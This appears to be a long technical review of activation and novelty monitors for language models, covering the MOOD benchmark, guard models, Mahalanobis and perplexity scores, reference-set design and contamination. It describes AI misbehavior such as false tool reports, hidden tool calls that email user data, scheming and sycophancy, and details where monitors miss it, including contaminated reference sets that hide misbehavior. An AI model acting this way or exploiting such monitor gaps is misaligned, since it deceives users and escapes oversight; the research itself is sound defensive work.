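Activation monitors usually read hidden layers, and one can apply the energy formula there too by treating activations as logits. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) tests this on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Choosing the best layer for each OOD dataset raised average AUROC on far-OOD data from 0.91 to 0.96. But that choice required seeing the OOD data, and in some layers the OOD images had lower energy than the normal ones. Without this knowledge, combining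 the energies of all layers gave at best 0.89, worse than using the logits alone.

### When energy is worth using

Energy makes most sense on a classifier with several informative classes. For example, an operator might train a classifier on activations to sort benign sessions into 20 kinds of task, such as debugging, translation and tax questions. A session that resembles none of them may produce weak evidence for all 20, and the energy score can reflect this without a stored reference set. The operator could also try giving each kind of task its own yes-or-no output. Softmax confidence takes no extra computation, so the operator can compare it with energy on unfamiliar sessions.

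Such a score would still miss misbehavior within a familiar task. If a coding assistant falsely reports that its tests passed, the classifier can correctly label the session as debugging with high confidence, and the energy will be low. Next-token scores have the same weakness. A model trained to insert specific malicious code may give each token of it a probability close to 100%, so its confidence scores would be at least as high as during honest work.

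## Combining a novelty score with a classifier of known misbehavior

A guard model flags known kinds of unsafe conversation, and a novelty detector flags anything unusual, so each might catch misbehavior that the other misses. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested this idea on language models. They built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

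### How MOOD keeps misbehavior unfamiliar

Companies train guard models on so much safety data that it is hard to find misbehavior outside their training data. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations. They took prompts from a public collection and had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent. Another model scored how harmful each conversation was, and they used the scores to label it safe or unsafe. They restricted each monitor to these conversations, 533,620 general instruction-following examples and a pretrained language model.

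The test sets contain seven kinds of misbehavior that the researchers kept out of training:

| Misbehavior | Conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | The assistant answers a question about sabotaging an airplane, written in a simple letter code |
| False tool reports | 1,458 | A tool returns an error, and the assistant says it created the playlist |
| Hidden tool calls | 1,488 | Asked whether 17 is prime, the assistant also emails the user's data to someone |
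| Insecure code | 1,998 | The assistant writes a database query that an attacker can hijack |
| Scheming | 1,006 | The assistant's visible reasoning plans to lure an angry driver into danger |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | The assistant showers a user with praise for wanting to skip a check on spark plugs |
| Controlling behavior | 1,499 | The assistant urges a user to lie and make a scene in a shop |

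The jailbreak, tool and coding sets have unfamiliar prompts. The other three use familiar kinds of prompts but unusual responses.

Feng and colleagues checked for leakage by giving a language model a description of each kind of misbehavior and asking it to find matches in samples of the data. It found matches in 93–100% of test conversations and usually in less than 1% of training conversations. The largest exception was controlling behavior, with matches in 7.8% of the guard model's training sample. They attribute most of the training matches to the language model's errors. Still, the guard model was best at catching controlling behavior, so that behavior may not have been entirely new to it.

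Each monitor's threshold was set to flag 1% of 2,160 safe test conversations of the familiar kind. Only about 22 conversations score above each threshold, so its position is somewhat noisy. The 1% also doesn't include false alarms on unfamiliar conversations.

### The detectors and the weighted sum

Feng and colleagues compared five kinds of detector:

- The guard model is a pretrained language model that they trained to classify whole conversations as safe or unsafe.
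- The ensemble consists of five guard models and uses the highest of their scores. If the five disagree about unfamiliar conversations, the highest score should rise.
- The perplexity detector is a language model trained to predict safe conversations token by token. It gives a high score to text that it finds hard to predict.
- The Mahalanobis detector fits one Gaussian to the guard model's activations on safe training conversations, using the last layer at the last token.
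- The instruction-tuned judge is a language model trained to follow instructions, without special safety data. It reads a set of written rules and scores how well a conversation follows them. With another prompt, it rates its own uncertainty.

For a text of T tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T),

where p_t is the probability that the model gave to token t. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10.

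To combine a guard model with a novelty detector, Feng and colleagues used a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score.

The weight λ is necessary because typical Mahalanobis distances run from 50 to 100, while the guard's logits are much smaller. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the monitor raises an alarm above 5:

| Conversation | Guard logit | Distance | Combined score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
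| Ordinary, safe | −4 | 60 | 2 | No |
| Known misbehavior | 2 | 60 | 8 | Yes |
| New misbehavior | −2 | 95 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Harmless, in an unfamiliar language | −4 | 100 | 6 | Yes |

A larger λ makes the monitor more sensitive to novelty but can make it worse at catching known misbehavior. The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false alarm rate. This requires no examples of new misbehavior, so an operator could do the same. However, losing a single familiar case is enough to rule out a larger λ, so the rule may sometimes give a useful novelty score almost no weight.

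### Large gains on jailbreaks, almost none on deceptive tool use

The main results use Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Average recall was 38.8% for the guard alone, 44.8% with the Mahalanobis distance and 45.7% with perplexity added as well. These averages include familiar misbehavior, of which the guard alone already caught 90.8%. Leaving it out gives lower averages but slightly larger gains:

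| Misbehavior | Guard | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False tool reports | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behavior | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
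| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from jailbreaks and scheming. No combination in the table catches even 10% of the deceptive tool use or insecure code. The monitor with both novelty scores did no better on these two than raising alarms at random on 1% of conversations, which would catch 1% of each.

Even the gain on jailbreaks may come from detecting unusual text rather than misbehavior. MOOD has no test set of harmless requests written in letter codes, and a novelty detector might flag those just as readily as harmful ones. The scheming set has a similar problem, because its responses include a visible plan that ordinary responses lack.

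Feng and colleagues plotted the top principal components of the activations in their largest Qwen guard model. Familiar conversations mostly lay along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling responses also lay along it, which may explain why the distance helped less with them. Deceptive tool use and insecure code lay far from the line and showed the largest relative gains, but started near zero. On this model, adding the distance raised recall from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code and from 32.0% to 54.2% on jailbreaks.

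The choice of activations mattered a lot. With Gemma 2 9B, the guard model's last-token activations gave the 44.8% average. Averaging the guard's activations over all tokens gave 39.3%, and the original pretrained model's last-token activations gave 39.4%, both barely better than the guard alone. Feng and colleagues suggest that training the guard to classify conversations from the last token makes the activations there more informative.

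### Why the ensemble and the judge did badly

The ensemble's average recall was 37.1%, slightly below that of a single guard. Its five members gave highly correlated scores, so the highest score differed little from the others. If all five give a new kind of deception a low score, taking the maximum can't help. When their scores differ on safe conversations, taking the maximum raises those scores too, so the threshold must be higher.

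*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found a similar problem in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tended to overrate the same responses, while models with different pretraining agreed less. An ensemble of guards built on different pretrained models might therefore work better, though it would need several times as much compute.

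When the judge scored how well conversations followed the rules, its average recall was only 18.2%. It occasionally gave very bad scores to safe conversations, so keeping false alarms at 1% required a very strict threshold. With five of the six models that Feng and colleagues tried, recall was zero. Adding the judge's uncertainty rating to the Gemma 2 9B guard was more useful, raising average recall from 38.8% to 41.2%.

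### When perplexity works

Perplexity raised recall most on jailbreaks, by about 15 percentage points. It also helped with sycophancy, where flattery makes many tokens surprising. It did worst on deceptive tool use, where only a few tokens are unusual. In one MOOD conversation, the user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a function for calculating mortgage payments, an obvious mistake that gives very few tokens high perplexity.

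Averaging over the whole conversation hides such mistakes. Suppose ordinary tokens have an average surprise, −log p, of 2. Ten tokens with a surprise of 8 raise the average of a 500-token conversation only to 2.12, while 40 tokens with a surprise of 4 raise the average of a flattering 100-token reply to 2.8.

Scoring short stretches of text separately reduces the dilution. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested this "windowed" perplexity on twelve families of jailbreak. One family adds odd-looking strings to the prompt. At a 1% false alarm rate, the method caught every example of that family on three of four models and 25% on the fourth. But its average recall over all twelve families was 9–17%, because many jailbreaks are fluent.

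Fluent text can even make unfamiliar inputs look more normal than familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), Ren, Luo and colleagues trained a model to summarize BBC articles, then gave it articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The perplexity of its summaries detected the new sources with an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing. The Mahalanobis distance between output activations reached 0.94.

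An alternative is to score a text by the ratio between the probabilities that a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version give it, as Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) did in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. If a rare name is equally hard for both models to predict, it doesn't affect the ratio. MOOD's perplexity detector is a fine-tuned model, so anyone who builds it already has both models needed to compute this ratio, but Feng and colleagues did not test the ratio.

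### What happens with harmless Swahili conversations

MOOD includes one set of unfamiliar but benign conversations. Feng and colleagues took 500 safe conversations of the familiar kind and translated them into Swahili by machine. They kept the thresholds that gave 1% false alarms on familiar conversations:

| Monitor | Average recall, including familiar misbehavior | Benign Swahili conversations flagged |
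|---|---|---|
| Guard | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard with judge's uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Guard with perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard with both novelty scores | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis distance made the monitor flag nearly every Swahili conversation. Perplexity gave most of the same gain in recall with about a ninth as many of these false alarms. An operator who expects unfamiliar languages and can't update the reference data quickly might reasonably prefer perplexity.

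Adding 20 benign Swahili examples to the reference data removed most of the false alarms without lowering average recall. So few examples can have a large effect when the reference data varies little in the direction that Swahili shifts activations. Suppose the Gaussian summarizes 40,000 conversations, and Swahili shifts activations by 10 in a direction where the variance is 0.01. That direction then adds 10²/0.01 = 10,000 to the squared distance. Twenty Swahili examples raise the variance to about 0.01 + (20/40,000) × 10² = 0.06, which cuts the contribution to about 1,700.

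The higher variance also makes the monitor less sensitive to misbehavior that shifts activations in the same direction, such as a jailbreak written in Swahili. MOOD has no test set for this kind of misbehavior, so the unchanged recall doesn't rule out a loss of sensitivity.

The bigger practical problem is that someone has to notice the new traffic and confirm that it is harmless before adding examples. Suppose a service has 100,000 benign conversations a day, and 2,000 of them are suddenly in Swahili. At the measured rates, the monitor would raise about 980 false alarms on the familiar traffic and 1,968 on the Swahili conversations, tripling the reviewers' workload. Adding the 20 examples would then reduce the Swahili alarms to about 152. A new file format or group of users could cause the same problem again.

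Reviewers could easily recognize a change to Swahili and find 20 examples in minutes. Unfamiliar benign traffic with no obvious common feature would be harder to correct for, though it might also trigger fewer alarms.

### Larger models and more varied training

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with three sizes of model from each of two families. The table shows average recall including familiar misbehavior:

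| Model | Guard | With Mahalanobis | With both novelty scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 43.0% | 40.8% |

The smallest Qwen guard combined with both novelty scores reached 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% reached by a guard alone with about 20 times as many parameters. Feng and colleagues cite this result as a reason to use OOD detection, but it does not hold for Gemma, where the smallest combined monitor reached 34.8% and the largest guard alone reached 40.4%. The combined Gemma monitor also performed worse at 27 billion parameters than at 9 billion. The researchers suspect that the training settings, which they kept the same for every size, did not suit the largest model.

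More varied training data might reduce the need for novelty detection. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained further guards on some of the held-out misbehavior and tested them on the kinds still missing. In one version, they trained a separate guard on each of the six other kinds and counted a case as caught if any of the six flagged it. In the other, they trained one guard on all six together. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, next to the original guard with both novelty scores:

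| Misbehavior | Any of six guards | One guard, six added kinds | Original guard with both novelty scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 68.6% | 61.2% | 70.0% |
| False tool reports | 28.4% | 30.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 23.5% | 40.7% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 58.4% | 81.6% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 58.8% | 58.2% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behavior | 90.7% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
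| Average | 47.0% | 51.8% | 39.2% |

A single guard trained on everything together clearly beat the six separate guards only on hidden tool calls and scheming. Feng and colleagues conclude that varied data helps with some kinds of misbehavior but isn't enough on its own. However, the comparison puts the single guard at a disadvantage, because each of the six guards is allowed a 1% false alarm rate, so together they may flag up to 6% of safe conversations.

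The last two columns are more useful for deciding where to spend effort. Broader training gave an average recall of 51.8%, compared with 39.2% from adding novelty scores. Part of this difference comes from similarities between test sets, especially the two on tool use. The added examples were also all misbehavior, so the guard may have learned to flag tool use in general. Feng and colleagues did not report how much novelty scores would add to the more broadly trained guard, which is closer to what a company would deploy.

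### Should novelty detection be standard?

Feng and colleagues argue that OOD detection should be a standard part of monitoring, and adding the Mahalanobis distance did raise average recall on all six models, by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points. The gain depends heavily on the threshold. With Gemma 2 9B, recall rose from 33.7% to 34.9% at a 0.5% false alarm rate and from 44.1% to 56.3% at 2%. The paper also reports two different figures for the combined monitor's recall at 1%, 44.8% in the main results and 43.1% in the comparison of thresholds.

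An operator could instead lower the guard's threshold. At a 2% false alarm rate, the guard alone had an average recall of 44.1%, almost the same as the guard combined with the Mahalanobis distance at a 1% false alarm rate. Suppose the guard still raised no alarms on Swahili at the lower threshold. If more than about 1% of benign traffic resembled the Swahili set, which is a small share for a general-purpose assistant, lowering the threshold would cause fewer false alarms than adding the distance.

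Better scores could strengthen the case for novelty detection. MOOD did not test nearest-neighbor distances, the local outlier factor or the relative Mahalanobis distance. *COMBOOD* (2026) combines nearest-neighbor and Mahalanobis distances for image classifiers, and a similar combination would be easy to try on a guard's activations. For now, the results justify testing a novelty score alongside a guard, but not deploying one by default without a plan for unfamiliar benign traffic.

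### When a sum is the wrong rule

Feng and colleagues describe their idea as flagging a conversation if it looks either unsafe or unfamiliar. But in a weighted sum, a very low unsafety score from the guard can cancel a high novelty score, so an unfamiliar conversation may go unflagged.

The likelihood ratio shows when this is a mistake. Suppose a share w of all misbehavior is of known kinds and the rest is new. Then

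p(x | bad) / p(x | normal) = w · p(x | known) / p(x | normal) + (1 − w) · p(x | new) / p(x | normal).

The best score therefore adds two ratios. But a guard's logit is roughly the logarithm of a ratio, and so is a squared Mahalanobis distance if new misbehavior is spread evenly, so adding the logit and the squared distance roughly multiplies the ratios. Suppose w is one half, so both ratios count equally. One conversation has ratios of 0.01 for known misbehavior and 1,000 for new misbehavior, and another has 4 for both. The correct scores are about 500 and 4, so the first conversation is far more suspicious. Multiplying the ratios gives 10 and 16, which ranks the second conversation higher.

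*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar rule for classifiers that can decline to answer. The best rule adds the probability that the label is wrong to a weighted ratio of OOD density to normal density. This result supports adding the novelty score to the classifier's score only if the novelty score approximates that ratio.

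When one ratio is much larger than the other, adding them is nearly the same as taking the larger one, which resembles having two separate alarms. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare a sum with separate tests on two independent scores that follow standard Gaussians on normal data. The table applies their comparison to larger shifts, at a total false alarm rate of 1%:

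| Average shift in the two scores | Recall of the sum | Recall of separate alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 42% | 67% |
| 2 and 2 | 69% | 48% |
| 3 and −3 | 1% | 66% |

Summing the two scores works better when both rise moderately, but separate alarms work better when only one rises, and much better when the other falls. An operator looking for misbehavior that the guard scores as safe conversation should therefore try separate alarms first.

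In Tehabsim and colleagues' results on Llama-3, for example, a probe caught an average of 42% of jailbreaks across twelve families at a 1% false alarm rate. It caught none of the jailbreaks with odd-looking strings, but windowed perplexity caught all of them. Running both alarms would raise the average to at least 50%, with a false alarm rate of at most about 2%.

### Putting scores on a common scale

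Separate alarms have to share the false alarm budget. Magesh and colleagues convert each score to a p-value, roughly the fraction of held-out benign cases that score at least as high. With two scores and a 1% budget, their basic rule raises an alarm if either p-value is at most 0.5% or both are at most 1%. They then adjust the cutoffs to guarantee the false alarm rate even when the scores are correlated. The guarantee covers only normal data like the held-out cases, so it would not prevent the Swahili alarms.

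*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) also describes Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values. Two p-values of 2% would trigger an alarm under Fisher's method but not under the basic rule from Magesh and colleagues. P-values of 0.4% and 90% would trigger an alarm only under the basic rule. Fisher's usual cutoffs assume independent scores, but a guard's output is unlikely to be independent of its own activations.

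Ren and colleagues added the percentile ranks of perplexity and a relative Mahalanobis distance to predict how people would rate summaries of both familiar and unfamiliar documents. The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with human ratings, compared with 0.39 for the distance alone and 0.30 for perplexity alone. Ranks put the two scores on the same scale, but they don't show how extreme an outlier is, since a score just above all the others gets the same rank as one far above them.

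A curved rule can protect the main classifier's performance on familiar data. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that a linear sum of confidence and a novelty score made an image classifier worse at recognizing its own errors. Their rule multiplies the classifier's uncertainty by a factor that stays near 1 for familiar inputs. For a monitor, this could be

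combined score = P(unsafe) × (1 + exp(z − 3)),

where z is how many standard deviations the novelty score is above its normal average. The factor is 1.05 at z = 0 and about 21 at z = 6. A conversation that the guard considers 2% likely to be unsafe would thus score 0.02 if familiar and 0.42 if very unusual. However, this rule would still miss novel misbehavior if the guard put its probability close to zero.

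### Reviewing cases before acting

A two-stage monitor uses a low-compute score to choose cases for more careful review. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a production system for blocking jailbreaks in which a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system refuses only 0.05% of production queries and has a computing overhead of 3.5%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) sets two thresholds on the probe score, and a language model reviews only the cases that fall between them.

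Both systems start with a trained probe, but a novelty score could also send cases to the reviewer. This would make a looser threshold practical. In MOOD, the guard with the Mahalanobis distance had an average recall of 56.3% at a 2% false alarm rate on familiar conversations. Harmless Swahili conversations, if flagged, would go to the reviewer instead of being refused.

The 56.3% is an upper limit, because the reviewer also has to recognize the misbehavior. A reviewer trained like MOOD's guard would probably dismiss most hidden tool calls, since the guard caught only 2.8% of them. The instruction-tuned judge caught 14.7%, even though it did much worse overall. A reviewer that works differently from the guard may therefore be more useful than a larger copy of it, and a person may still have to check the most unusual cases.

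## Choosing the reference set of normal behavior

For a novelty detector, the reference set is the definition of normal behavior. If it holds only English conversations, a harmless question in another language counts as abnormal, as the Swahili conversations did in the MOOD tests. Two monitors that use the same model, layer and score can therefore disagree about the same conversation. A builder can draw on four main sources of examples:

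| Source | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text, such as web pages and books | Great variety at little cost | Most of it isn't conversation, and some of it is malware, scams and other material the monitor should catch |
| Safety-training conversations labeled safe | The labels already exist | Real users may ask for different things |
| Verified deployment traffic | It matches what the monitor will see | Someone has to check it, and privacy rules may limit storage |
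| Examples of a single task | Small departures stand out | Everything outside the task looks abnormal |

A more varied reference set makes a monitor less sensitive. Suppose misbehavior shifts activations by 4 units in some direction. If the reference set is coding sessions with a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, the misbehavior is 4 standard deviations from the mean. If it is web text with a standard deviation of 5, the same shift is only 0.8 standard deviations, well within the normal range. A harmless shift of 4 units, such as one caused by a new programming language, would also fall within that range. An ideal reference set would vary in every harmless way but not in the way misbehavior does. In practice, a builder rarely knows which directions are harmless and which indicate misbehavior.

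### Alice, Bob and the unchanging name

The most direct evidence on reference sets comes from "quirky" models, which Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model given a Bob prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 12 + 14 = 36.

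The reference set contained only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each task, and the detector had to separate Bob's questions from Alice's in the hardest quarter. This imitates a real constraint, because people can't check a model's answers to every question. The Mahalanobis distance between probe outputs reached the average AUROC of 0.90–0.95 mentioned earlier, with values close to 1 on most tasks where the models had clearly learned to answer differently for Bob.

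These results may be too good, because every reference prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous prompt contained Bob. A detector could get a perfect score by reacting only to the change of name. Johnston and colleagues therefore created 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The reference set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. Since none of the test names appeared in the reference set, a detector could no longer pick out the Bob-like prompts by their unfamiliar names. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, AUROC improved only on modular addition, and on many other tasks it fell a lot.

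EleutherAI also reran the original probe-based method with the new names, and the results were significantly worse. Its researchers had thought the change might matter little, because a good probe should ignore the name.

In a deployed monitor, a detail that never varies in the reference set would cause false alarms. If every stored session came from one company, had the same system prompt or used the same date format, the monitor could flag a harmless session just for lacking that detail. The original quirky test did not reveal this problem because every prompt with a new name also involved misbehavior. A builder should let irrelevant details vary in the reference set as much as they do in real use. Benign test cases also need as many new details as the bad ones, or the test will overstate how well the monitor works.

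### Results by task

With the new names, the local outlier factor (LOF) had an average AUROC of 0.846 on Mistral 7B and 0.762 on Llama 3.1 8B. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 and 0.741. Results varied widely by task. The table gives AUROC for scores combined across layers, both for LOF and for a method that also uses unlabeled test data:

| Task | Mistral, LOF | Mistral, with test data | Llama, LOF | Llama, with test data |
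|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (four tasks on Mistral, five on Llama) | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Is a city's population above a given number? | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Is a city in the Northern Hemisphere? | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Is a review positive? | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Is this the answer to a science question? (SciQ) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.39 |

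Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic and close to chance on several other tasks. Some of the low scores on Llama came from the hemisphere, sentence and science questions, where Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. Without those three tasks, the LOF average on Llama rises to 0.84. The detector did fail on the population and review questions, where Llama had learned Bob's rules.

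The detectors seem to have responded to the model being in its Bob mode, whether or not this led to an error. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer by luck, and on those questions LOF had an average AUROC of 0.841 on Mistral, compared with 0.807 on questions where Alice and Bob disagree.

Changing the score made little difference. The AUROCs of LOF and the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so a monitor that fails with one will probably fail with the other. Even their ranking is uncertain, since EleutherAI reported an average of 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, above LOF's 0.846.

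Unlabeled test data helped more, raising the average AUROC to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Much of the gain on Mistral came from the sentence and review questions, where LOF had done badly. The method in the table first rescales activations so that the reference set varies equally in all directions. It then gives extra weight to distance along the direction in which the test data vary most.

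An operator could do the same with a batch of recent traffic, but the experiment's conditions were unusually favorable. Bob's cases were common in the test data, and those in each task all followed the same rule, so they created one strong new direction. Misbehavior is much rarer in real traffic, so the strongest new direction would more likely come from a new group of harmless users. Two other methods that fitted Gaussians to the test data averaged 0.83 and 0.78 on Mistral, no better than LOF.

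### When the mix of answers changes

Choosing easy questions for the reference set also selected for one answer. In the population task, the easiest questions were about the largest cities, so the correct answer was always yes, while for the hard questions it was always no. In SciQ, more than 99% of the correct answers were yes in the reference set and more than 99% were no in the test. Mallen and colleagues left the population task out of their anomaly-detection results because its easy questions all had the same answer. Johnston and colleagues kept both tasks to see how the detectors would perform.

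A reversal like this can make misbehavior look more normal than good behavior. For example, suppose a detector responds only to whether the model is about to answer yes, and the model always answers yes in the reference set. On the hard questions, Alice correctly answers yes 1% of the time, while Bob's faulty rule leads him to answer yes 40% of the time. Bob then resembles the reference set more often than Alice does, and the AUROC is about 0.31. This may partly explain the SciQ result, where the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.46 across Mistral's layers.

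The reversal doesn't always ruin detection. On the population task, EleutherAI found that the Mahalanobis distance perfectly separated Alice's cases from Bob's on Mistral. In a middle layer, the direction of greatest variation separated the two, and the second direction separated easy questions from hard ones, so the change in difficulty lay along a different direction from the misbehavior.

Even a perfect AUROC would not make such a monitor ready to use. AUROC compares the monitor's scores on Alice's hard questions with its scores on Bob's, and both sets of questions can be far from the easy ones in the reference set. A threshold based on the easy questions might therefore flag nearly all the hard ones. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that this could make choosing a threshold difficult.

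The same bias could easily enter the reference set of a coding assistant. Sessions in which the code works and the tests pass are the easiest to verify. If the builder stores only those, an honest report that the tests failed will look unusual, while a false report of success will look familiar. The reference set also needs verified examples of honest reports of failure. In general, the builder should look for any difference between the stored examples and normal use that resembles the difference between good and bad behavior.

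### Gaps in a large reference set

Collecting more examples doesn't guarantee that they cover normal use. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) built a reference set of about 206,000 activation vectors for each of six language models. The set covered mathematics, programming, exam questions and general instructions, along with harmless examples from two datasets of harmful content. It also included cases where the model correctly refused to comply with an attack. Including these refusals helps to separate misbehavior from the circumstances in which it usually occurs, because being attacked is no longer unusual in itself.

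One of their detectors uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few of its 16,384 features. The detector sorts the reference examples into 50–200 clusters and measures how far a new case is from the center of the nearest cluster, using only the features that are most often active. When the benign test cases came from the same sources as the reference set, the average AUROC across three kinds of unsafe content was 0.76–0.94, depending on the model.

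Chen and colleagues then added benign cases from two datasets missing from the reference set. One asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and the other consists of ordinary requests for help. They kept a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar benign cases, and later corrected the scores using a small labeled sample:

| Model | AUROC with the new benign cases | New benign cases flagged | Flagged after correction |
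|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.27 | 92% | 0.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.52 | 73% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 16% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.39 | 83% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.75 | 12% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.45 | 62% | 2.6% |

On three models, the detector tended to rank benign cases as more suspicious than unsafe ones. The AUROC figures are lower than most operators should expect, because more than half of the benign test cases came from the two datasets missing from the reference set. The share of new cases flagged doesn't depend on that mix, and it was still 12% on the best model. Almost the same reference set worked far better on some models than on others, so a builder can't judge a reference set's coverage from a list of its contents.

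The correction rescales the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe cases and 1% of the new benign ones. It relies on the two kinds of cases falling mostly into different clusters. With these labels, AUROC rose to 0.96–0.99, and with only about ten labeled examples of each kind it still rose to 0.73–0.89. However, 1% of the unsafe cases is more than 3,000 examples. A supervised linear probe reached 0.95–0.98 on the same test, so an operator with that many verified examples of misbehavior has less need for a novelty detector.

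Without such examples, the operator can still add benign ones, such as the 20 Swahili conversations added in MOOD. Chen and colleagues warn that an operator with too many false alarms may loosen the threshold instead, which makes the monitor miss more unsafe cases everywhere. Adding benign examples mostly affects the region around them, so it is usually the better first response.

### Misbehavior in the reference set

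A reference set drawn from real traffic may include some of the misbehavior that the monitor should catch. With k-nearest-neighbor scoring, k similar examples of misbehavior are enough to hide later cases like them. Suppose one kind of misbehavior occurs in 0.1% of sessions, and the operator stores 10,000 sessions at random. On average, 10 of them will contain it. With k = 10, there is a 54% chance of storing at least 10 such sessions. If their activations are close together, the monitor will then fail to flag that kind of misbehavior.

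Even imperfect review helps a great deal here. If reviewers remove 90% of the bad sessions, about one remains on average, and the chance that ten or more remain falls to about one in ten million. With k = 1, a single remaining session is enough to hide the misbehavior, and the chance of that is still 63%. These figures assume that reviewers miss sessions at random, but if they consistently fail to recognize one kind of misbehavior, all ten examples stay in the store. Collecting more examples doesn't help either if k grows in proportion.

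The Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness. Let ε be the share of the reference set taken up by one kind of misbehavior, which shifts activations by Δ in a direction where normal data have variance v. As the Swahili examples did, the bad ones raise the variance in that direction, here to about v + εΔ², so a new case of the same kind adds about

Δ² / (v + εΔ²)

to the squared distance. This is always less than 1/ε, however large the shift. With 1% contamination, the limit is 100. In a monitor that reads 4,096 independent directions, the squared distance averages about 4,096 on normal cases, and the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is about 210 higher. The monitor would catch at most about 10% of this misbehavior. With 0.1% contamination, the limit is 1,000, and a large enough shift would still trigger the alarm.

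Keenan and colleagues measured the effect of contamination on an image classifier with a backdoor. Their detector doesn't compare activations. It makes small changes to the model's weights and checks whether the model's error on a new image rises and falls along with its errors on trusted images. The best version compares the image with each class of trusted images separately:

| Contamination of the trusted set | AUROC |
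|---|---|
| None | 0.997 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.988 |
| 2% with the same trigger | 0.968 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.878 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.997 |

Contamination hid only the kind of misbehavior that was in the trusted set. The decline was gradual because the detector averages over many trusted images. A nearest-neighbor monitor could fail much more abruptly. Contaminating 1% of the 2,500 trusted images means adding 25 bad ones, which is enough to hide the trigger from a monitor with k = 25 or less if their activations are similar.

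Misbehavior can also get into the calibration set, the separate examples, meant to be benign, that determine the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) proves that, under realistic conditions and without an adversary, this contamination keeps false alarms within their target but typically reduces recall. For example, with a 1% target and 1,000 calibration cases, the threshold is just below the ten highest scores. If 20 of the cases are misbehavior and have the highest scores, the threshold falls in the middle of them, so the monitor misses about half of similar misbehavior and raises almost no false alarms.

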